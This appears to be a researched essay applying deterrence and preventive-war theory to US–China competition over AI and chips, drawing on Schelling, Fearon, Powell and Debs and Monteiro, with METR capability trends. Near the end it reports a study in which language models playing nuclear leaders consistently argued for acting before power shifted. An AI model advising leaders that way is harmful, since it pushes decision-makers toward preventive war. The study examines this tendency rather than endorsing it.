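# Deterrence under rapid technological change in AI and semiconductors

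## What deterrence requires, and how AI and chips differ from older weapons

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to do something it has not yet done, by convincing it that the act would fail or do it more harm than good. Governments have long practised deterrence, but most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had to discourage a nuclear attack that neither could physically stop. The theory now has to cover a different kind of power, as the United States and China compete over artificial intelligence (AI) and the advanced semiconductors, or chips, on which it runs. Taiwan, which China claims as its own, makes most of the best chips. Washington and Beijing each have reason to deter the other from exploiting a lead in these technologies, and Washington also wants to deter an attack on Taiwan.

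*Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) traces the sustained study of such threats in modern social science to *Arms and Influence* (1966), by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two of the book's chapters supply most of the field's vocabulary. In one, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or holds something by strength, whatever the other side wants. Coercion works by influencing the other side's choice, so the victim must have something to lose and a way to avoid losing it.

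Deterrence is coercion meant to keep a rival from starting something. Schelling coined "compellence" for coercion meant to make a rival stop or reverse something already under way. *The Art of Commitment* explains the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across a road deters, because the oncoming driver must then decide whether to crash. A driver who wants the parked car moved has a harder job. He must approach so fast that only the parked driver can prevent a collision, yet leave that driver enough time to start the engine. Compellence therefore needs a first move and a deadline, as well as a clear statement of how much compliance would be enough. Deterrence has an advantage here, as the Western garrison in West Berlin shows. Nobody could mistake what those troops were there to resist. Had they pushed into East Berlin to make Soviet and East German forces give way, Schelling observes,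 nobody could have told how far those forces were supposed to withdraw.

Schelling notes that a threat meant to end a continuing activity is partly compellence, even when the side making it prefers to call it deterrence. The United States and China are both already building AI, so a threat meant to make either of them stop would be partly compellence too. A threat against a particular use of AI that has not yet happened is much closer to deterrence.

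Deterrence can work by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial makes the rival expect the act to fail. For example, sea mines and anti-ship missiles around Taiwan would deter an invasion if Chinese planners expected them to sink the fleet. Deterrence by punishment makes the rival expect harm that outweighs the gain, even if the act succeeds. Nuclear retaliation deters purely by punishment. Schelling remarks that a hundred million Soviet deaths would have been useless for stopping a Soviet attack, since the threat was to inflict them afterwards.

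Either kind of deterrence works only if the threatening state is able and willing to carry out its threat, the rival knows both of these things, and the rival believes that holding back will keep it safe.

How much capability a state needs depends on the kind of threat it makes. Deterrence by denial requires keeping up with the rival, because opposing strengths can cancel each other. A weaker state can still deter by punishment if it can hurt the stronger one badly, because one side's ability to inflict pain does not cancel the other's in the same way.

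A state's will to fight is hardest to establish when what it is defending is abroad. Schelling points out that no one doubted that American forces would defend California, but some Frenchmen doubted that they would defend France. American willingness to defend Taiwan is open to the same doubt.

Deterrence depends as much on what the rival believes as on the facts. Schelling borrows an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist walks about London with explosives in his pocket and a detonator in his hand. The chemist explains that the police leave him alone because they believe he would set off the explosives, and that the explosives alone would not protect him.

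Assurance is the condition for deterrence that people most easily forget. The threat "One more step and I shoot" deters someone only if he also believes he won't be shot if he stops. A rival who expects to suffer anyway has no reason to hold back, and if he expects an attack, he has a reason to strike sooner. Fear of an attack years away can also lead to a preventive attack, one meant to stop the other side from becoming stronger.

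### From lithography machine to model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers through an immense amount of arithmetic until the model's output is good. Anyone who has the numbers can then run the model on suitable chips. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, lists complex algorithms, large quantities of good data, and computing power as three ingredients of current systems. Of these, computing power ("compute") is the one that depends on a long industrial supply chain.

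The AI supply chain starts with lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto a silicon disc coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the machine generates by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. A fabrication plant, or "fab", repeats the exposure for each layer, etching and depositing material in between. Finishing the chips on a single disc takes months. Another plant then mounts the processors beside stacks of very fast memory. Data-centre operators connect tens of thousands of these assemblies and supply the power to run them. An AI developer uses them to train a model for weeks or months, and then to run it for customers.

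| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML in the Netherlands is the only seller |
| Other chipmaking tools | Mostly American and Japanese firms, such as Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia leads; Google, Amazon and AMD also design them, and Huawei does so in China |
| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips; Samsung and Intel also make them; China's SMIC works without EUV machines |
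| Fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta; in China, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance |
| Frontier models (the most capable at a given time) | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; the main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba |

Control is tightest near the start of the chain, where ASML and TSMC each hold a chokepoint, a step with so few suppliers that they can cut others off. No country owns the whole chain. American firms dominate chip design and frontier models, but they depend on Dutch machines and on Taiwanese factories about 180 kilometres from the Chinese coast. Control is weakest at the end of the chain, because a frontier model that took a fortune in chips to train can be copied with a file transfer.

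### Where AI and chips strain the four conditions

Nuclear weapons suited deterrence theory fairly well. They were physical objects with one purpose, governments owned them, and governments could count each other's silos by satellite. AI has none of these features. Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, follows the scholar Michael Horowitz in calling it a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a bomb. Armed forces can use it to sift intelligence, advise commanders, guide drones, or attack and defend computer networks. Each use may affect deterrence differently, so Lonergan doubts that military AI will have a uniform effect.

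Of the things deterrence requires, AI probably does most to weaken the rival's knowledge of what a country can do. Rand (2023), in *Reducing Strategic Risks of Advanced Computing Technologies*, notes that inspectors can examine and test hardware, whereas an advance in software leaves no physical object to track. Rand argues that a government cannot verify the quality and scope of the AI inside another country's systems, so its strategists rely on impressions, which hype distorts even at home. Inspecting the software would not settle the matter either. Lonergan notes that engineers often cannot trace why a model produced a given answer, and that firms keep their models and training data secret. Even supposedly open models are only partly disclosed.

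AI models are harder to track than missiles because they can be copied. Deleting a model, unlike dismantling a missile, may leave other copies in use, and a thief can steal a model without removing it from its owner's computers. An outsider who knows how many models a country has developed still knows little about how many copies are running or what they are doing. Chips are easier to count because they are physical objects made in a small number of factories, but a chip count measures only potential capability. The same chips can support a stronger model once someone finds a better training method.

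Rapid obsolescence undermines capability. A threat that rests on having the better AI model lasts only as long as the lead does, whereas a warhead from the 1980s can still destroy a city. The measured gap between American and Chinese models is a matter of months. This is a serious weakness for denial, which depends on relative strength. Punishment is less exposed, because a state that falls behind in AI keeps its nuclear missiles unless AI helps the other side find and destroy them. Rand lists better tracking of mobile nuclear launchers as a possible risk but adds that practical limits may prevent it.

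Private ownership complicates the question of whether a government is willing to carry out a threat. Companies develop the frontier models and make the chips, and Lonergan points out that a government may need their cooperation to carry out a threat, or may have to deter a foreign company rather than a foreign state. The companies' interests may differ from the government's. For example, a chip designer loses sales when its government cuts off a large customer. The technology is also dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications, so an attack on a rival's data centres would also harm its banks and hospitals, and perhaps foreign firms that rent space there. A rival who can see these drawbacks has reason to wonder whether the threat is a bluff.

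Dual use also weakens assurance and hinders arms control. A government that promises restraint cannot easily demonstrate it while its firms keep building commercial data centres, because those centres could soon be used to train a military model. Lonergan warns that if a state delegates decisions to fast-acting AI systems it cannot readily recall, its rival may doubt that backing down in time would spare it. But Lonergan also notes that fast, autonomous retaliation is difficult to thwart, which can make a threat of punishment more credible. AI that drew sound conclusions from large amounts of intelligence could also help deterrence by reducing misjudgements about a rival's strength and intentions, provided the systems were reliable and their data unbiased.

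Lonergan is sceptical that a state could deter a rival from developing some future, far more capable AI. The threatening state would have to describe something that does not yet exist and name reliable signs that the rival was close to it. If everyone expected the prize to be enormous, perhaps no available threat would outweigh it. Deterring specific military uses in specific situations looks more manageable, although opacity makes violations hard to define there too. Lonergan does accept that a state can credibly put power supplies, data centres and access to advanced chips at risk. Hardware is easier to threaten than software because its manufacture is slow and concentrated.

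### Months, years and decades

The most widely used measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, or estimates the time where it has no good measurement. METR then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model usually works several times faster.

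In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the update.

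The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doublings also may not all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

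A defence planner would have further reservations, because METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check and military work often does not. Faisal describes a new METR test of judgement in which models had to design an AI evaluation for METR to use in its own research. METR's staff found none of the designs good enough. Faisal also relays the investor Ramez Naam's calculations from data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart gave figures 41 and 33 times higher. The speed of change is therefore well established on checkable work, but there is much less evidence about how far it translates into usable military strength.

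Chip manufacturing capacity changes more slowly than AI capability. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, about four and a half years later. At the current rate, METR's measure would double fifteen times over a period that long.

Weapons take even longer to deliver. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reviewed 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The average time to deliver a capability had risen to more than 12 years, and GAO expected it to rise again because several programmes were postponing milestones without reporting a later delivery date. The Pentagon has a faster track meant to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies.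 In December 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* called the 12-year average too slow to keep pace with rapidly advancing technology, and found that the reforms the armed services began in 2025 still fell short of leading companies' practice.

The 12-year figure is for large systems and overstates the delay for software, because an army can load a new model onto computers it already has. The ships and aircraft that would carry out a threat over Taiwan cannot be fielded that quickly. A state that finds itself behind in late 2026 could not open a new advanced chip plant until about 2031, if it takes as long as in Arizona, or field a typical new weapon system until the late 2030s. Its quick options are to copy software, obtain more chips from existing plants, or threaten the rival with the forces it has now.

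## Why fast shifts in power can provoke an attack

A state that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to fight while it is still ahead. But war harms both sides, and the rising state has good reason to offer concessions until it is strong enough to defend itself, so some settlement should exist that both governments would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that any explanation of war between rational governments must show what stops them from reaching that settlement. One obstacle is that governments hide their strength and exaggerate their resolve to get better terms. Another is the commitment problem: a state cannot make a binding promise not to build up its strength or not to exploit that strength later. Faster shifts in power make this problem worse.

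### A promise that nobody can enforce

Suppose that a rising state, A, and a declining state, B, share benefits worth 100 a year, such as territory, trade and influence. Today each has an even chance of winning a war. The winner would take everything, but the fighting would permanently destroy a fifth of the benefits, so B can expect 40 a year from fighting now (half of 80). Next year A's chance of winning will rise to 80%, and A could then expect 64 a year from fighting. A will then accept nothing less than 64, which leaves B with at most 36 a year, so B does better by fighting now and expecting 40.

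A permanent split of 55 for A and 45 for B would suit both of them better than war today, and A could offer it sincerely. But once A was stronger, it could break the deal and demand at least 64, and no court or police force could stop it. Compensating B in advance may not prevent an attack either. If A handed over all 100 this year, B would get 60 more than from fighting this year, but 4 less in every later year. B would still attack if it valued next year's benefits at more than about 94% of this year's.

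Fearon stresses that a declining state may attack even when the two sides understand each other perfectly and it does not expect to be attacked later, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of the Russian army in this way. A stronger Russia could have pressed its interests in the Balkans at the expense of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary without ever invading. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there, but in Fearon's view such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon does not claim that this fear caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, and their fear of decline made them more willing to gamble.

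Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reduces the logic to a comparison. Let Δ be the rise in A's chance of winning from one period to the next, and let d be the fraction of the benefits that war destroys. If both governments care about the future almost as much as the present, B attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side measures how much power shifts in one period, and the right side is what the two states save by staying at peace. In the example, Δ is 0.3 and d is 0.2, so the shift is worth 0.24, which is more than the saving of 0.2.

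Speed matters because the comparison covers one period at a time. If A gained the same 30 points over ten years, each year's shift would be worth only 0.024. Each year, A could give B enough of what peace saved to keep it from attacking, and B would lose little by waiting because it would be almost as strong the next year. A period is best read as the time a government needs to notice a change and act on it. A one-year rise is gradual for a government that can react within weeks, but sudden for one that needs two years.

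Under Powell's condition, if war would destroy half of what is at stake, Δ would have to exceed 1 for a shift in power to provoke an attack, which is impossible because Δ is a change in a probability. If two states can devastate each other with nuclear weapons, a shift in power should therefore not make all-out war worthwhile, unless the attacker expects to escape retaliation or keep the fighting small.

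The same mechanism can operate when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, and Fearon attributes this largely to the Finns' belief that Stalin would use the islands to press for more. Fearon later showed that such disputes need not end in war if each small concession shifts power only slightly. Powell explains that the danger comes from a concession that shifts power a lot at once. Advanced chips can create either kind of shift. A government can adjust chip sales one shipment at a time, but control of Taiwan's chip plants would pass all at once, if the plants still worked after changing hands.

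*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the commitment problem to AI that outperforms people at most mental work. If the United States got such AI well before anyone else, other governments might fear for their countries' survival. Patell and Guest doubt that such a large advantage is technically possible, but the fear alone could tempt a rival to attack first. An American promise of restraint would be hard to believe for two reasons. Penalties for breaking it that look heavy today could seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. American intentions could also change if new people took office or dominance came within reach. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue more generally that greater power makes a state's threats more credible but its assurances less credible. Winning an AI race could therefore weaken the assurances that deterrence depends on.

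Patell and Guest report that researchers give dramatically different estimates of how likely a fast shift in power is to lead to war, and no past case is similar enough to settle the question. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument and finds a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence.

### When the rival chooses whether to arm

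In Fearon's and Powell's accounts of preventive war, power shifts on its own, as when one economy grows faster than another. Debs and Monteiro (2016) object in *Known Unknowns* that large, fast shifts usually result from a state's decision to build up its forces. A government can double its army in a year, but not its population or industry.

Arming is a decision, so a rival can try to deter it. If everyone could see a state begin to arm, and its rival would certainly attack in response, the state would not arm and there would be no war. In Debs and Monteiro's account, the danger comes from arming that might go unseen.

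AI fits each account only in part. Commercial firms drive most of the progress, so a government may face a shift in power that its rival's government did not decide on and could not easily halt. Fearon's and Powell's reasoning covers that case. Debs and Monteiro's model applies better to a secret state project to build a much stronger AI model, or a quiet transfer of commercial chips to military work.

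The model has two states, a target and a deterrer, and two periods. The target may arm, and the deterrer may attack to prevent it. In each period, they divide benefits worth a total of 1.

1. The target secretly decides whether to arm. Arming costs k and adds to its strength only in the second period.
2. The deterrer looks for evidence. If the target is arming, the deterrer finds proof with probability p. If the target is not arming, the deterrer never finds any. Proof is therefore always genuine, but a lack of proof could mean either thing.
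3. The deterrer attacks or offers the target a share of the benefits. An attack ends any arming.
4. The target accepts any share at least as good as it could get by fighting, so the deterrer offers exactly that.
5. In the second period the two states divide the benefits again. If the target armed without being attacked, it can now hold out for more.

Let E be the extra share an armed target gets in the second period, discounted because it comes later. The deterrer loses whatever the target gains, so E is also what the deterrer would save by attacking. Let C be the benefits that the deterrer would have kept in peace but that fighting would waste.

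If E ≤ C, the deterrer never attacks, even with proof, because living with an armed rival is no worse than a war. If E ≤ k, the target never arms, because arming brings in no more than it costs. If E is larger than both, the deterrer attacks whenever it finds proof, so arming pays off only if it goes undetected. The target's expected gain from arming is then (1 − p)E. If this is no more than k, the target does not arm and the deterrer has no reason to attack. This is deterrence by denial, because the target is deterred by the expectation that an attack would destroy what it had built.

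When the deterrer cannot reliably detect arming, the only stable outcome is one in which neither side can predict what the other will do. If the target were sure to arm, the deterrer would attack even without proof, and the target would have wasted its money. If the target were sure not to arm, the deterrer would leave it alone, and the target would then gain by arming in secret.

The target arms with probability

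q = 1/[p + (1 − p)E/C].

At that rate, a deterrer that has found no proof still thinks there is a C/E chance that the target is arming. An attack would then save it E with probability C/E, which equals the attack's cost, so it is indifferent between attacking and waiting. It keeps the peace after an unclear signal with probability

r = k/[(1 − p)E].

At this rate, the target's chance of arming without being detected or attacked, multiplied by E, equals k, so the target is indifferent too. Real governments do not choose at random, but q and r can also describe the probability each government should assign to the other's choice.

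### A worked example

Let E be 0.4, C be 0.2 and k be 0.1. Peace is secure if (1 − p) × 0.4 is no more than 0.1, which requires p to be at least 0.75. Suppose that the deterrer would detect arming only half the time. Then q is 2/3 and r is 1/2. Out of twelve such confrontations, the average results are these:

| What the target did | What the deterrer found | Attacked | Left in peace |
|---|---|---|---|
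| Armed | Proof | 4 | 0 |
| Armed | No proof | 2 | 2 |
| Did not arm | No proof | 2 | 2 |

Eight of the twelve confrontations end in war, a probability of 2/3. In two of those eight wars, the deterrer attacks a state that was not arming. Two other targets arm and are not attacked. Given what the deterrer knows, attacking is as good a choice as waiting, so its mistaken attacks are not careless.

If the stakes double, so that E is 0.8, peace requires p to be at least 0.875. If p stays at 0.5, the target arms less often, but war becomes more likely because the deterrer is now willing to attack without proof once it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the target is arming, down from an even chance before. In more than half of the wars, the deterrer attacks a state that was not arming.

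| Case (k = 0.1 throughout) | Target arms | Peace after no proof | War | Wars against a state that was not arming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.4, C = 0.2, p = 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| E doubled to 0.8 | 40% | 25% | 80% | 56% |
| E doubled to 0.8, p cut to 0.2 | 29% | 16% | 85% | 70% |
| C halved to 0.1, otherwise as in the first row | 40% | 50% | 60% | 50% |

The last row shows what happens when attackers lose less by attacking, as they might with sabotage. Targets arm less often and war becomes slightly rarer, but the share of attacks that are mistakes doubles.

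Debs and Monteiro treat E and p as separate quantities. Their model implies, though this is not one of their results, that a larger and quicker shift could raise E and lower p together. A larger shift raises E by giving the armed state more to extract, and a quicker one raises it by bringing the gain sooner, so governments discount it less. A quicker shift also lowers p because the rival has less time to find out. If an intelligence service has a 20% chance of discovering a secret project in each quarter, it has a 59% chance of discovering one that takes a year, but only a 20% chance of discovering one that takes three months. The third row of the table combines the 20% chance with the doubled stakes. War becomes only slightly more likely than in the second row, but the share of wars that are mistaken rises to 70%.

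But p might also rise with E, because a project that needs hundreds of thousands of chips and its own power station is easier to spot than a small one. The worrying case is a sudden advance in software that makes existing chips far more useful without new construction. How well governments can detect either kind of advance depends on their intelligence and inspection, and E is also uncertain for AI. The model shows only which combinations of p and E would be dangerous.

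### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro interpret the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a mistaken preventive war of the kind their model describes. American leaders had reason not to be reassured by a lack of evidence, because inspectors had found after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than Western intelligence services had supposed. The attacks of 11 September 2001 then made American leaders far more afraid of what a hostile state might do with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which means a higher E in the model. They also expected a short war, which means a low C.

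Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. They found no proof of a revived nuclear programme, but could not rule one out to the American government's satisfaction. The United States invaded the following March, and its own investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Iraq had told the truth about this but could not prove it. A country wrongly suspected of a secret AI project would have the same problem, made worse because software is harder to inspect than a nuclear plant.

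The Iraq case fits the model imperfectly. The model assumes that the deterrer knows what a war will cost, but American leaders did not foresee that troops would stay in Iraq until the end of 2011 and that almost 4,500 of them would die. If they had, they might have concluded that C was greater than E. People also disagree about how much the suspected weapons mattered to the decision. If the Bush administration wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein for other reasons, better detection would not have prevented the war. Iraq shows that a powerful state can attack without proof and be wrong, but a single case cannot show how often states fight mistaken preventive wars.

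### Where the model is too simple

In the model, one state chooses whether to arm and the other chooses whether to attack, but the United States and China each face both choices. Each could be racing ahead in secret while unsure whether the other is too. Other countries also give an attacker reasons to hold back. An attack that exhausted both sides might let a third country take the lead, and the victim's allies might retaliate. Stopping one rival also gains less when there are several possible rivals.

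The target is not always clear either. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A government could therefore mistake a private firm's progress for a military programme, even if the firm's own government had little control over it.

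In the model, good detection keeps the peace because the target knows that arming would probably trigger an attack. This result depends on the assumption that proof is never false. If innocent activity sometimes looked like proof and targets never armed, every alarm would be false, and a sensible deterrer would ignore them all. Targets could then arm safely. So once false alarms are possible, some arming and some attacks must occur even when detection is very good. In the worked example, p = 0.9 would be more than enough for peace without false alarms. With a 5% rate of false alarms, war occurs in about 8% of confrontations, and half of those wars are mistaken. These figures come from an extended version of the model, which Debs and Monteiro did not publish, and they depend on the numbers chosen.

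An attack may also fail. With an even chance of success, it would save the deterrer an expected 0.2 in the worked example, which only just covers its cost. Even a successful attack may only delay the target. Debs and Monteiro allow for this in a longer version of their game, where an attack prevents the target from arming for N periods. When governments are patient, the attack is worthwhile only if the armed target would extract more than C/(N + 1) in each period, where C is the cost of the attack. For example, if an armed rival would extract 0.05 a year and an attack costs 0.2, the attack must delay the rival's arming by more than three years to be worthwhile.

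That counts against many attacks on AI projects, because someone may have copied the model to another site, and a data centre is quicker to replace than a chip plant. However, a government that expected AI to become decisive within a year or two might think even a short delay would let it reach that point first. The longer game gives another reason for caution about effective attacks. As N rises, targets arm less often, but the deterrer attacks without proof at the same rate, so a greater share of its victims are innocent.

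The model also simplifies the target's losses by assuming that the deterrer offers the target in peace exactly what it would get from war. An attack therefore leaves the target worse off only by the money it spent on arming, which is why peace requires such good detection. If the two states instead agreed to share equally what peace saved, the target in the worked example would receive 0.1 more in peace than in war. It would then have something to lose, so detection would need to work only 60% of the time instead of 75%. Concessions can thus partly make up for poor intelligence. But in Debs and Monteiro's longer game, the more the deterrer has to concede every year, the more attractive it finds a single attack that would end the concessions for a while. Such an agreement can therefore fail even between very patient governments.

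Disbelief in superintelligence and the risk of nuclear escalation may also keep leaders from attacking over AI at all. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), states have historically turned to preventive war when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but they probably would not do so here. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, in which case they would set E in the model too low to justify a war. China and the United States also have nuclear weapons, which makes C enormous for any attack that might escalate. Disbelief could disappear quickly if a striking demonstration persuaded leaders that the technology was real, and they would then have less time to react than if they had taken it seriously from the start. Nuclear weapons are a more durable deterrent, though they deter an open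 attack on a rival's territory more strongly than covert interference with a data centre.

Leaders may also come to rely on AI systems for advice in such a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In every game that involved a shift in power, the models' reasoning favored acting before the balance changed. This is weak evidence about what they would do elsewhere, because the scenario given to the rising side described its opportunity as one that might not come again. The games do suggest that a model will readily generate arguments for acting if its instructions present a crisis as an opportunity that may soon pass.

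### Hedging instead of attacking

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the deterrer can only attack or make an offer. Real governments can also take intermediate measures, such as restricting trade, strengthening alliances or building up their own forces. Yoder (2019) argues in *Hedging for Better Bets* that limited containment can remove the case for preventive war by revealing what the rising state wants.

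A hostile rising state has good reason to cooperate until it is strong. Suppose it could gain 3 by seizing something now, or 10 by cooperating and waiting. It will cooperate, so nobody can tell it from a friendly state. Now suppose the declining state applies some containment even to rising states that cooperate, which cuts the value of waiting from 10 to 2. The hostile state then does better to seize what it can at once, which reveals its hostility. A friendly state doesn't want to seize anything, so it keeps cooperating, and its cooperation is now evidence that it is friendly. These numbers only illustrate Yoder's reasoning. In Yoder's model, the signal is good enough to dissuade the declining state from war even when the shift in power is large, but states with no real quarrel still compete to some extent.

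Schram and Yoder reach a similar result in *Putting Yourself Out There*. In their model, the rising state chooses how far to push, and the declining state can respond with anything from inaction to full-scale war. Because limited responses are available, war does not occur, and the rising state can show good intentions by holding back. They argue that this challenges the view that states frequently fight preventive wars by mistake against rivals with no hostile intent.

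However, better tools for limited conflict are not always stabilising. Schram's *When Deterrence Fails* studies a rising state that does not know how good its rival is at limited conflict. The rising state therefore cannot tell how fast it can grow without provoking interference or war, and improvements in the rival's abilities can make matters worse. Cyberattacks fit this case well because states keep their best methods secret, as those methods would soon stop working if revealed.

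The historical evidence for hedging is encouraging but limited. Yoder's 2013 dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline*, examined four cases, including Britain's opposition to a rising Germany in the 1890s and the American failure to oppose the Soviet Union's rise during the Second World War. The cases largely supported the theory, but the leaders were mostly unaware that they could learn about a rival's intentions through limited opposition. A government unaware of this may misread the rival's response, for instance by taking a friendly state's angry reaction to containment as proof of hostility.

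In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) is more cautious about what rising states can communicate. They have strong incentives to wait until they are stronger, and gestures that would convince a rival often leave even a friendly state more vulnerable. China's cooperative behaviour in the early 2000s did little to settle American doubts, because observers knew that a hostile China would have behaved the same way while it was weaker. The United States responded by hedging, and Yoder notes that the result was competition short of war. This is consistent with the 2019 model, but it does not show that Washington learned much about China's aims by hedging.

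Hedging helps a government find out whether a rival's goals conflict with its own, but in Debs and Monteiro's model the deterrer already knows that they do and is unsure only whether the target is arming. Yoder's 2019 model still allows for preventive war in that situation, when the two sides are bargaining over something and know that they want incompatible things. Taiwan is such a dispute. Limited containment might still help Washington and Beijing each judge what the other would do with powerful AI in the rest of the world, if there was enough time. A hostile state that needed ten years to overtake its rival would have to accept ten years of containment while pretending that its goals were compatible, whereas one that needed only six months would lose much less by pretending.

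## How large an advantage a lead in AI could bring

American AI models are a few months ahead of Chinese ones. China would have little reason for a preventive attack if that lead soon fades, but a strong reason if the lead could grow into lasting military superiority. Strategists call the most extreme form of such superiority a decisive strategic advantage. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines this as the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

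The argument that a lead in AI could bring dominance has four steps: AI speeds up AI research, the gains compound so that a small lead grows, the leader turns its better AI into weapons or cyber power, and rivals fail to copy or counter it in time. If any step does not hold, the leader may still gain a great deal, but not dominance.

### Whether AI research can feed on itself

Developers have used AI for years to write code and make their chips run more efficiently. "Recursive self-improvement" is the general term for using AI to build better AI. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, AI that builds its own successor without human help is not yet possible but may be close.

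People disagree about how much AI self-improvement would change. Anthropic and many supporters of tight technology controls argue that the United States has limited time to use its larger supply of compute, and that delay could let China take the lead. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang and other technology figures play down self-improvement as one more step in normal development. Both camps have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell them chips. In a 2023 survey of AI experts cited by *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, more than half gave at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

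Automating research would not by itself make progress accelerate, because later discoveries may be harder. Suppose each round of improvement doubles the productivity of AI researchers. If the next round needs three times as much work, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows. If it needs only one and a half times as much work, it takes three-quarters as long. After a first round lasting a year, the next would take nine months and the one after that less than seven. If this pattern continued, any number of rounds could in theory fit into four years.

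Something would stop the process before that, most likely a shortage of compute. Researchers test ideas by training models, and the chips limit how fast a training run can go, however clever the researcher is. If experiments take up half the time in a project, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would only double the project's speed. AI might learn to manage with fewer or smaller experiments, but adding chips would be slow because chip plants take years to build. Even a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years, according to *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026). A leader months ahead would therefore have to extend its lead mainly with the chips it already had.

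Sytsma's report, for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, models when a lead grows and when it fades. It compares two economies by the gap in the quality of their AI, x, and the gap in how widely they use it, z. Each gap tends to close as the follower imitates the leader. But wider use also generates experience that improves the models, and better models encourage wider use. In the simplest version, with plenty of hardware,

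yearly change in x = −ax + bz

yearly change in z = −cz + rx.

Here a and c are the rates at which the gaps close by themselves, and b and r measure how strongly each gap widens the other. The lead grows if br is greater than ac. For example, if both gaps close at 20% a year, ac is 0.04. The lead then shrinks by about 10% a year if b and r are both 0.1, and grows by about 10% a year if they are both 0.3. Self-improving AI would make a negative, because a lead in quality would then widen by itself. In Sytsma's most extreme case, where automated research quadruples the pace of software progress, the lead keeps growing even assuming that only half of this progress matters for quality and that copying and leaks wipe out three-quarters of the extra lead.

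Sytsma ran thousands of simulations in which the leader began with a head start of 3 to 24 months. The lead eventually faded in 20–24% of them. In 39–62%, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. These shares are not forecasts, because Sytsma lacked evidence on b and r and drew them evenly from the range between 0 and 1, most of which favours the leader. If both gaps close at 20% a year, the lead would grow for about five-sixths of the possible pairs of b and r.

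In Sytsma's simulations, 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap included self-improving AI, but the gap still took about ten years to open on average. Sytsma also states that economic dominance need not bring military dominance, and ten years would give a nuclear-armed rival time to respond.

### From better models to better weapons

The political scientist James Fearon, who developed the commitment-problem account of preventive war, doubts that military power will change as quickly as AI improves. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon points out that turning a brilliant design for a drone swarm into a weapon still takes factories, production methods and thousands of small decisions. The armed forces must then learn to use the swarm, and American weapon programmes are already slow. Fearon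 suspects that the biggest military gains will go to the country that uses AI to reorganise its defence industry, which is as much a political task as a technical one.

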